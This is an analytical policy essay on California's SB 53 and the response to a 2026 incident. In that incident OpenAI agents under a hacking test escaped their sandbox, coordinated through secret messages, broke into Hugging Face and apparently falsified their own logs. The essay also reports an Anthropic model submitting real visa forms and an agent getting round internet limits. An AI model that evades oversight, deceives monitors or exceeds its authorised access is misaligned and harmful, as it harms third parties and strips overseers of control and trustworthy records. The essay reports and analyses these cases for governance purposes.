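In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how good its models were at hacking. It ran them in an isolated environment and switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the agents, models that carry out a series of actions without supervision, escaped that environment and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data. According to OpenAI, they were looking for the answers to the test. The test required hacking, but nobody had told the agents to attack a real company.

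METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations that OpenAI allowed to investigate, found that around 1,200 agents had discovered a message board where agents left each other secret messages. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected the intrusion to its own testing. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

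OpenAI's announcement came only five days after Hugging Face's, while SB 53 would have allowed 15 days from discovery. But a legal duty to report might have made more difference earlier. OpenAI acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May, and Reuters later linked its agents to the hijacking of a German website that month, according to Mission Local. If the law had required reports of such events, and OpenAI had recognised what was happening, the state could have known about the problem before July.

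Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar failures, in which their systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes another case, which Anthropic disclosed in October. Its model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Between May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed.

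### Applying SB 53's definition

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. The Hugging Face attack clearly falls outside three of them:

| What SB 53 covers | The Hugging Face attack | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to, changes to or theft of a frontier model's weights, resulting in death or injury | No reported death or injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | An autonomous cyberattack, but no reported casualties or damage near $1 billion | No |
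| Loss of control that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury | No |
| Deception of the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Secret messages and falsified activity logs during a hacking test | Arguable |

The second kind shows how much the scale of the damage matters. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes both, but the reported harm was far too small to meet it. Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion in September, so the attack evidently had not ruined the company.

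The fourth kind is harder to rule out. Mission Local reported that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deception aimed at OpenAI's monitoring. The law makes an exception only for tests designed to provoke deception of the developer, and this test was designed to measure hacking, although KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI could argue that a hacking test without the usual filters encourages models to get around all kinds of controls.

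The incident would also have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents could now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody had directed. After saying that, the company would find it difficult to maintain that the attack showed no increase in risk.

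Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The hearing was about two weeks before METR and Redwood published their findings, so he may not have known about the falsified logs. His office continued to defend the law's narrow scope afterwards.

### How narrow the definition should be

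A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. This is reasonable, because AI companies suffer ordinary break-ins and software faults like any other business, and an office that received a report on each one could miss the important ones. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* also praises the law for basing its rules on demonstrated risks and for producing information that lawmakers can use to refine them.

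The events of July weaken both arguments. OpenAI has since told the attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If several companies had similar numbers, the state would receive only a few hundred reports, which an office could sort through. The risk has also been demonstrated, but under the state's interpretation, the developer did not have to send lawmakers the information they would need to respond.

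Senator Wiener told KQED in July that he still thought SB 53 was strong and that he had worked to produce a bill Newsom would sign. He later told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident through "multiple state pathways". He did not name the pathways there, but SB 1047's yearly outside audits would have begun in 2026. An auditor might have found weaknesses in OpenAI's test environment, though perhaps not the previously unknown software flaw the agents used. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, would also have come closer to covering the attack, because it counted the failure of critical controls even when nobody was hurt.

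Two members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local they had no regrets. Khanna wanted a federal institute to regulate the kind of training he blamed for the incident. But Congress had not created one, so his alternative to a state law was not available in July.

In August, OpenAI proposed a monitoring duty that closely fits the attack. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the duty would cover conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information. Monitoring would not inform the state unless the law also required the developer to report what it found.

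### What the state would do with a report

According to the statute's text as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a report under SB 53 only has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The law does not require logs or other technical evidence.

LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws do not say what investigation should follow a report or what evidence a developer must keep. This matters more when the system under investigation can falsify its own records. Investigators would then need copies of the logs that the system could not alter, and a company that had not kept such copies before an incident could not produce them later.

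*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace with Scott Singer as lead writer, examines the decisions California still has to make about which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be, and how to sort incident reports by urgency. The state also needs more people and organisations able to test models, enough information about serious incidents, and a plan for AI that fully automates AI research.

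The Carnegie report defends SB 53 mainly as a way to generate evidence for later rules. On that reasoning, the reporting threshold is one of the law's most important parts. The Hugging Face attack shows that California set the threshold too high or applied it too strictly. Some of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or California's emergency office, which gives them practical knowledge but also a stake in how the state implements the law.

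### California sues OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the attack in September and soon sent OpenAI a subpoena. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the subpoena was part of a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that Iowa was leading 15 states in a separate request for information and that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several AI developers.

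California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards.

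California makes two claims against OpenAI, neither of them under SB 53. It claims that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state will probably find the second claim harder to establish, because the main attack hit one company. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the potential harm to everyone who uses the internet outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

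The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. To use SB 53 here, the state would have to identify a specific promise in OpenAI's published framework that the company broke.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singled out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He told CBS News that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand its models' behaviour (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). But the attorney general's office alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

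OpenAI itself reported the 80 losses of control, and International Business Times UK notes that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The count depends on what OpenAI treats as a loss of control, so a company with a broader definition or better monitoring could report more cases without being more dangerous.

The state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 cases as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, though the court might count many more violations if OpenAI misled its customers. The other remedies could cost OpenAI much more. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

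### Auditors and emergency shutdowns

California had already begun to add the outside checks that legislators removed from SB 53 in 2025. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, which Mondaq describes:

- AB 1405 creates a public register. From 2029, only registered auditors may assess whether an AI company's internal controls comply with California law. They may not check their own earlier work or have an interest that would compromise their judgement.
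- SB 813 creates a voluntary higher grade, the independent verification organisation, for auditors that demonstrate expertise in AI risk. If someone sues a company over harm from a model, the court may treat an audit under this law as relevant evidence, but not as conclusive.

Neither law requires developers to get an audit. SB 813 gives companies some reason to pay for one, because it could help them in court, but a company that expected a bad result could decline.

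On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to start both schemes in 2027, about a year ahead of some of the original deadlines. The order also convened four experts to advise on stronger rules. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the resulting recommendations on 18 November. They would replace much of the discretion that SB 53 leaves to developers. The state would set minimum safety standards, and independent organisations would test models throughout training, development and release. The state could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

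CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists further proposals. The law would cover more kinds of incident, and developers would have 48 hours to report a critical one. They would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Contractors and former employees would gain whistleblower protection. The state might also assign auditors to companies to protect the auditors' independence. Rif Saurous of METR told a state hearing that evaluators were under "soft pressure" to keep good relations with the laboratories.

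The best-known proposal is the emergency shutdown power, or "kill switch". UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains how it would work:

1. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model.
2. They would order the least restrictive measure sufficient to remove the threat, and the order would take effect at once.
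3. The developer could ask a court to suspend it.
4. The state would lift the order when the danger had passed, then investigate what had happened.

The power to order a shutdown would probably not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until days after it ended. Officials cannot order a shutdown in response to an attack they don't know about, so the power depends on the monitoring and reporting duties proposed alongside it. It could be useful against a slower danger, or if a developer refused to stop after a first incident.

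None of these recommendations has legal force yet. On 23 November Newsom said his administration had drafted a bill and wanted the legislature to pass it within 30 days, before he left office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators could not introduce bills until 7 December, which left them about two weeks. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on legislation when he takes office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

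### Brussels and Washington

The European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack. The AI Act lets it request documents and information from a provider, and fine one that refuses or gives misleading answers. The Commission can therefore penalise the kind of refusal that Bonta alleges without first proving that the company's testing was unsafe. The Act is less clear on whether OpenAI had to report the attack as a serious incident, because that could depend on whether the damage to Hugging Face counted as serious harm to property.

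The Trump administration chose voluntary measures. On 29 September the president and senior figures from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed an accord on what Trump calls "super intelligence". CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes the accord as a statement of principles that commits the companies to "robust internal controls". Like the Seoul commitments of 2024, it relies on the companies to keep their word.

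After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. Hoefer reports that the group then asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for companies to notify the government. Federal agencies published voluntary guidance on preparing for incidents during training. The demand for immediate disclosure is broader than SB 53's reporting duty and sets a shorter deadline, but SB 53 carries a civil penalty. A developer that ignored the White House would mainly risk losing the administration's goodwill, which could still matter to a company that wants federal contracts.

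### Pauses and embedded evaluators

The developers themselves took some of the most disruptive measures. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that for two weeks in August the company paused part of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

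On 20 September, after OpenAI's August pause, another agent got around limits on its internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

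These decisions delayed OpenAI's work and probably reduced its revenue, so they are stronger evidence that its conduct changed than a new policy document would be. But OpenAI itself decided what to pause and when it was safe to resume, and the public had to rely largely on the company's account of what it had stopped.

Outside evaluators could check such accounts if they worked inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this an embedded assessment, in which independent evaluators get access comparable to an employee's to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents. Regulators already inspect banks, nuclear plants and food producers on site. METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026, when it spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring.

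The second was the investigation at OpenAI, where the terms of access limited what investigators could find. METR and Redwood worked on site for six days. They could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis. Mission Local adds that OpenAI restricted the inquiry to activity from 26 June to 13 July, a period of 18 days, although it had noticed irregularities in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or the quality of its response, so their report could explain what the agents under investigation did, but not whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

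In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators on a continuing basis, and Sam Altman promised similar access at OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every three months and keep editorial control, so that a company can remove sensitive details but not embarrassing findings. They also recommend that serious problems the company leaves unresolved go to its board and, eventually, to a government body.

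Developers have reasons to be cautious about on-site evaluators, who may see trade secrets and whose findings could become evidence in a lawsuit like Bonta's. Cooling-off periods and limits on what evaluators may take away can protect the secrets. Legal exposure is harder to reduce without weakening the assessment, because a finding that a company ignored warnings is useful to the public for much the same reason it is useful to a prosecutor. While access remains voluntary, a developer can avoid that exposure by narrowing the terms of access, as OpenAI did in August.

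## Whether the pressure caused the changes

Frontier developers changed their conduct in 2025 and 2026 while several things happened at once: new laws, lawsuits, more capable models and stronger competition. Pressure caused a change if, without it, the developer would have acted later, done less or done nothing. The claim that it did so has four premises:

1. Pressure on developers rose in 2025.
2. Their conduct changed.
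3. The timing and content of the changes fit the pressure.
4. Other causes do not explain the changes equally well.

The first premise, that pressure increased, is only partly true. Lawsuits over chatbots multiplied, the EU's duties began to apply, and California and New York enacted laws on frontier AI. But public concern stayed flat, and the federal government dropped its reporting requirement and tried to stop states from regulating AI. By autumn 2025, companies were under much more pressure over their treatment of teenagers than a year earlier. In deciding how much catastrophic risk to accept, they faced new disclosure duties, but the White House also wanted them to build faster.

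The second premise is true, but developers became more careful in some ways and less careful in others. They added protections for teenagers and published more safety frameworks. They also disclosed less about how they built their models and weakened many earlier commitments. If pressure only makes companies more careful, it cannot explain the reduced disclosure or the weakened commitments.

### Acting before a law requires it

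One economic theory is that companies restrain themselves to avoid being regulated. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998), a working paper that became a journal article in 2000, models a polluting industry. Firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to pay to organise and lobby for a law, and the firms sell their products under whatever rules result. If the firms cut pollution enough, consumers may decide that a campaign is no longer worth the cost.

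An invented example shows how this could work for an AI company. Suppose a law would cost the company 100, and voluntary action would cost it 20 but make the law less likely:

| Chance of the law without action | Chance with action | Expected cost without action | Expected cost with action | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 50 | 20 + 20 = 40 | Act |
| 20% | 10% | 20 | 20 + 10 = 30 | Do nothing |
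| 95% | 90% | 95 | 20 + 90 = 110 | Do nothing |

The company acts only if

cost of acting < cost of the law × fall in the law's probability

With these numbers, voluntary action is worthwhile for the company only if it cuts the chance of the law by more than 20 percentage points. If that chance falls from 50% to 20%, the company stops acting because there is too little risk left to remove. A nearly certain law can also discourage voluntary action. Maxwell and colleagues similarly find that firms do nothing if consumers find it too hard to organise, and may give up on preventing a law if organising is very easy.

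The result for a nearly certain law changes if voluntary work counts towards compliance. If the company has spent 20 of the 100 that the law would cost, its expected cost with action is 20 + 90% of 80, or 92, which is less than the 95 it would expect without action. The company is then preparing for the law more than trying to prevent it.

Companies may also leave the work to one another. Suppose five companies face a threat that has a 50% chance of costing each of them 100, and each company can spend 20 to cut that chance by six points. If all five act, the chance falls to 20%, and each has an expected cost of 40, including the 20 it spent. But if four have already acted, the chance is down to 26%, so the fifth expects to lose 26 by doing nothing and 40 by acting. All five can reason this way, in which case none acts and each expects to lose 50. A trade association can help by getting them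 to act together.

The evidence for the theory comes from American factories' releases of 17 toxic chemicals. Total releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, although no regulation required the cuts. Maxwell and colleagues used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that states with more members per person had lower releases for the same value of goods shipped. They allowed for the possibility that pollution affected membership. Researchers can't easily repeat this study for frontier AI, because a few developers sell much the same models in every state.

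In the model, voluntary pollution cuts are binding, like a cleaner production process built into a factory, but an AI developer can rewrite its voluntary safety framework whenever it likes.

Voluntary frameworks did not prevent SB 53 either, and they gave legislators a template for it. *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2016) argues that self-regulation may prevent a law, but if it fails, regulators may demand more from the companies that have already done the most. California does something similar by requiring each large developer to follow its own framework, so the developer with the most demanding framework has the most to comply with.

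Voluntary action may still have made the law milder. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which modest voluntary environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less likely to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. The California legislature did settle for a law that largely formalised what the leading developers already did, but Newsom's veto of SB 1047 had also given it a strong reason to ask for less.

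### Changing documents but not practice

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argue that organisations gain legitimacy and support by adopting the policies and departments that others consider proper, whether or not these help their work. Because following these policies closely can make the work less efficient, organisations keep them separate from their daily activities, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Their goals become vague, and they avoid inspection. Meyer and Rowan give the example of hospitals, which define their task as treating patients rather than curing them and try to ignore figures on cure rates.

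The theory predicts that AI developers will publish similar safety frameworks, behave differently from one another in practice, and resist close inspection. Similar frameworks are now weak evidence of decoupling, because SB 53 requires every framework to cover the same ten subjects. OpenAI did limit what METR and Redwood could examine after the Hugging Face attack, which fits the theory, but the company also had trade secrets and possible lawsuits to worry about.

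Developers described weakened commitments more vaguely than strengthened ones, which Zhu interprets as decoupling. Zhu also considers an alternative explanation, "structural secrecy", which the sociologist Diane Vaughan used to explain the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. It occurs when specialised staff each see only part of what an organisation is doing. This would cause the people who write a change log to miss some changes, but it would give them no reason to miss more weakenings than strengthenings.

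This is only modest support for decoupling, because Zhu compared documents with other documents, while decoupling is about documents and practice.

Developers did follow their documents in some cases. Anthropic, for example, gave Claude Opus 4 the stronger safeguards that its policy called for. Meyer and Rowan also point out that staff who publicly commit themselves to a policy may work hard behind the scenes to make it succeed, and they do not claim that decoupled policies are fraudulent.

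### Four tests of timing and content

#### Wording

One sign that a law shaped a document is that the document repeats wording that appeared in the law first. The order matters because SB 53 borrowed ideas, such as capability thresholds, from the companies' own frameworks. Anthropic's compliance framework copies SB 53's rule on revisions almost word for word. On 30 December 2025, two days before the law took effect, xAI renamed its Risk Management Framework the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, which is close to the term in SB 53.

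A developer can adopt a law's wording without making its own document stricter. In June 2026 xAI adopted the EU's term "systemic risk" in the same revision that removed its numerical limit on dishonesty. Change logs show that Anthropic revised its compliance framework's threshold for automated AI research in June and July 2026, and in July the company said it was aligning the framework with its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic says in that policy that the policy "may serve some regulatory requirements" but is not designed to be comprehensive. The law seems to have influenced the form of the compliance framework more than the level of risk at which Anthropic would act.

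#### Deadlines

Changes made to satisfy a law should cluster just before its deadlines. The dates in Zhu's collection allow a rough check. Eleven developers published 25 labelled versions of their frameworks between January 2025 and July 2026, not counting translations or files replaced under the same label. Nine of these, from eight developers, appeared between 3 and 20 February 2025. An even spread would have put fewer than one in an 18-day period. But the deadline at the time was voluntary, since companies had promised in Seoul to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit.

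No such cluster appeared before the legal deadlines. Companies published a total of three framework versions in the 30-day periods before the main deadlines (2 August 2025 and 2 August 2026 in the EU, 1 January 2026 in California). About four would have fallen in those periods if the versions had been spread evenly over time. The count misses responses in separate compliance documents, such as the one Anthropic published in December 2025, and in any framework that a company sent only to the EU's AI Office.

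xAI's December revision is the best individual case. It added five commitments, strengthened three and weakened one, leaving the other 39 materially unchanged. That is what a company might do if it checked an existing policy against a new law and filled the gaps. Changes to chatbots for minors also came close to outside events, but the events were lawsuits and hearings more than the dates on which laws took effect.

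#### Subjects

A law should have more effect on the subjects it covers than on others. An example from the chemical industry shows how to test for this. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut 17 chemicals voluntarily, which may have signalled that regulation would follow. Releases of those chemicals fell by 42% from 1991 to 1994, compared with 22% for the other chemicals companies had to report. Maxwell and colleagues note that critics accused the agency of overstating the programme's results, but comparing the two groups at least allows for whatever was reducing pollution in general.

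The same comparison for AI would need transparency scores from before and after the laws, and only the earlier scores exist. Companies already scored slightly better on risks and safeguards, which the laws cover, than on computing power, which the laws don't require them to disclose. Because that gap existed before the laws, later scores would suggest that the laws had an effect only if the scores on risks and safeguards improved by more than the others.

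Framework revisions offer some hints about whether regulation caused the changes. In March 2026 Anthropic added risk tiers for harmful manipulation to its compliance framework. The EU's Code requires signatories to consider harmful manipulation, but SB 53 does not mention it. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion, a closely related danger, in April 2025, before the Code existed. But these are different companies, so comparing them cannot show what either would have done without the Code.

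SB 53 also requires developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, which should have made their accounts of revisions more informative. In Zhu's data, developers left out or only partly announced 60% of the changes in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five after. Eight revisions are too few to show that the accounts got worse, but there is no sign of the expected improvement.

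#### A weaker threat

If companies make commitments only because of a threat, they should weaken them when it fades. Three revisions fit this prediction:

| Revision | Political setback for regulation | Time since the setback | Weakened, removed or moved, as a share of changes to existing commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | 16 days | 82% |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's AI order | 12 weeks | 94% |
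| Anthropic, February 2026 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws | 11 weeks | 93% |

These are the highest shares in Zhu's data, apart from one revision with a single change. But Anthropic is unlikely to have rewritten a long policy in the 16 days after the veto. In September 2025, when SB 53 had passed the California Assembly and was about to become law, Google DeepMind weakened 74% of the existing commitments it changed. In April 2026, while the federal campaign against state laws continued, Meta and Google DeepMind each weakened fewer than half of the existing commitments they changed. A fading threat of regulation may have made weaker promises easier to publish, but it is a poor predictor of which companies made them.

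### Other explanations

More capable models are the best explanation for the safeguards of 2025. Anthropic released Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on the same day, under the same laws and political conditions, but applied its stricter safeguards only to Opus 4, the more capable model. The policy that called for them also predated the pressure of 2025. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic published the first version in September 2023 and was the first company to publish such a policy. Earlier political pressure may have encouraged other companies to publish similar policies, but test results were the immediate reason for the new safeguards.

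Competition is a better explanation than public or government pressure for why companies withheld technical details and made some commitments depend on their rivals. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, notes that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments that its rivals did not match. This makes it harder to attribute the 2026 revision of its scaling policy to the laws of 2025.

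Reputational pressure and competition can together produce middling results. Wan and colleagues note that the five Frontier Model Forum members in their transparency index all scored in the middle. They suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a very high one. Public criticism could therefore push the worst performers to improve without giving the better ones a reason to do so.

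Demand from business customers may explain some differences between companies. The four companies in the index that mainly sell to businesses (AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM and Writer) averaged 68 points, and the other nine averaged 29. But Amazon scored only 39, and IBM's model cost far less to build than a frontier model. Business customers want to know about privacy, copyright and reliability, so they have less reason to ask what a developer would do if its model could help someone make a weapon.

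The convictions of founders and staff help explain why companies under similar pressure behaved so differently. Wan and colleagues attribute the wide range of scores in their index to how much each company values transparency, rather than to pressures on the whole industry. Convictions that stay the same cannot explain why a company changed, although they can affect how it responds to a new law or a dangerous test result. They can also lead a company to act when no written rule requires it. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if its policy did not require it.

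### How well pressure explains each change

The table shows how well the evidence supports the claim that pressure from 2025 onwards caused each change. A claim is well supported if the change's timing and content both point to pressure and no other cause explains the change as well as pressure does. It is plausible if pressure fits but another cause fits about equally well. It is unsupported if another cause fits better or there is no good evidence.

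| Change | Grade | Main reason | Evidence that would alter the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate documents for complying with the law | Well supported | They name the laws or copy their wording | Drafts written before the laws took shape |
| Protections for teenagers using chatbots | Well supported | They closely followed lawsuits, hearings and bills about children | Launch schedules fixed before those events |
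| First safety frameworks, February 2025 | Unsupported | The companies had promised them in Seoul in 2024 | Internal messages linking publication to a new bill |
| Safeguards against biological weapons, May and July 2025 | Unsupported | Test results triggered the companies' existing policies | A decision to add safeguards because of a bill, despite reassuring tests |
| Less frequent reviews of Microsoft's framework | Plausible | Microsoft cited regulation, but the law did not forbid more frequent reviews | Records showing that it had already planned the change to save money |
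| Other weakened commitments | Unsupported | Many came before the laws, and competition explains the most important ones | Legal advice to remove promises that a state could enforce |
| Greater transparency about models | Unsupported | Scores fell, and researchers gathered them before the main laws applied | A later index with larger gains on the subjects that the laws cover |
| Training pauses and embedded evaluators, 2026 | Plausible | They followed serious incidents, which also increased legal and political pressure | Board papers showing which concern decided the matter |
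| OpenAI's call for stricter rules, 2026 | Plausible | It followed the Hugging Face attack, but the rules would also bind OpenAI's rivals | Internal discussion of its reasons, or a retreat once attention faded |

The grade for teenagers' protections applies to when companies introduced them and whom they covered. OpenAI might eventually have added parental controls anyway, since many of its users were at school. But the lawsuits and bills concerned children, and OpenAI kept building protections for minors while it relaxed restrictions for adults. A general improvement in safety would not explain why OpenAI treated the two groups differently.

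The effects of pressure and genuine alarm are especially hard to separate in the pauses of 2026. When an agent breaks into another company's systems, its developer has both technical and legal reasons to stop training. OpenAI paused part of its training three months before California sued, but it could already expect investigations and claims for damages.

Some of the missing evidence may come out in court. Families and attorneys general suing OpenAI can ask for internal messages and launch schedules, which could show whether the company brought forward its protections for teenagers after the Raines sued. Evidence on decoupling will take longer. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require independent auditors to compare what each large developer does with what its framework promises.
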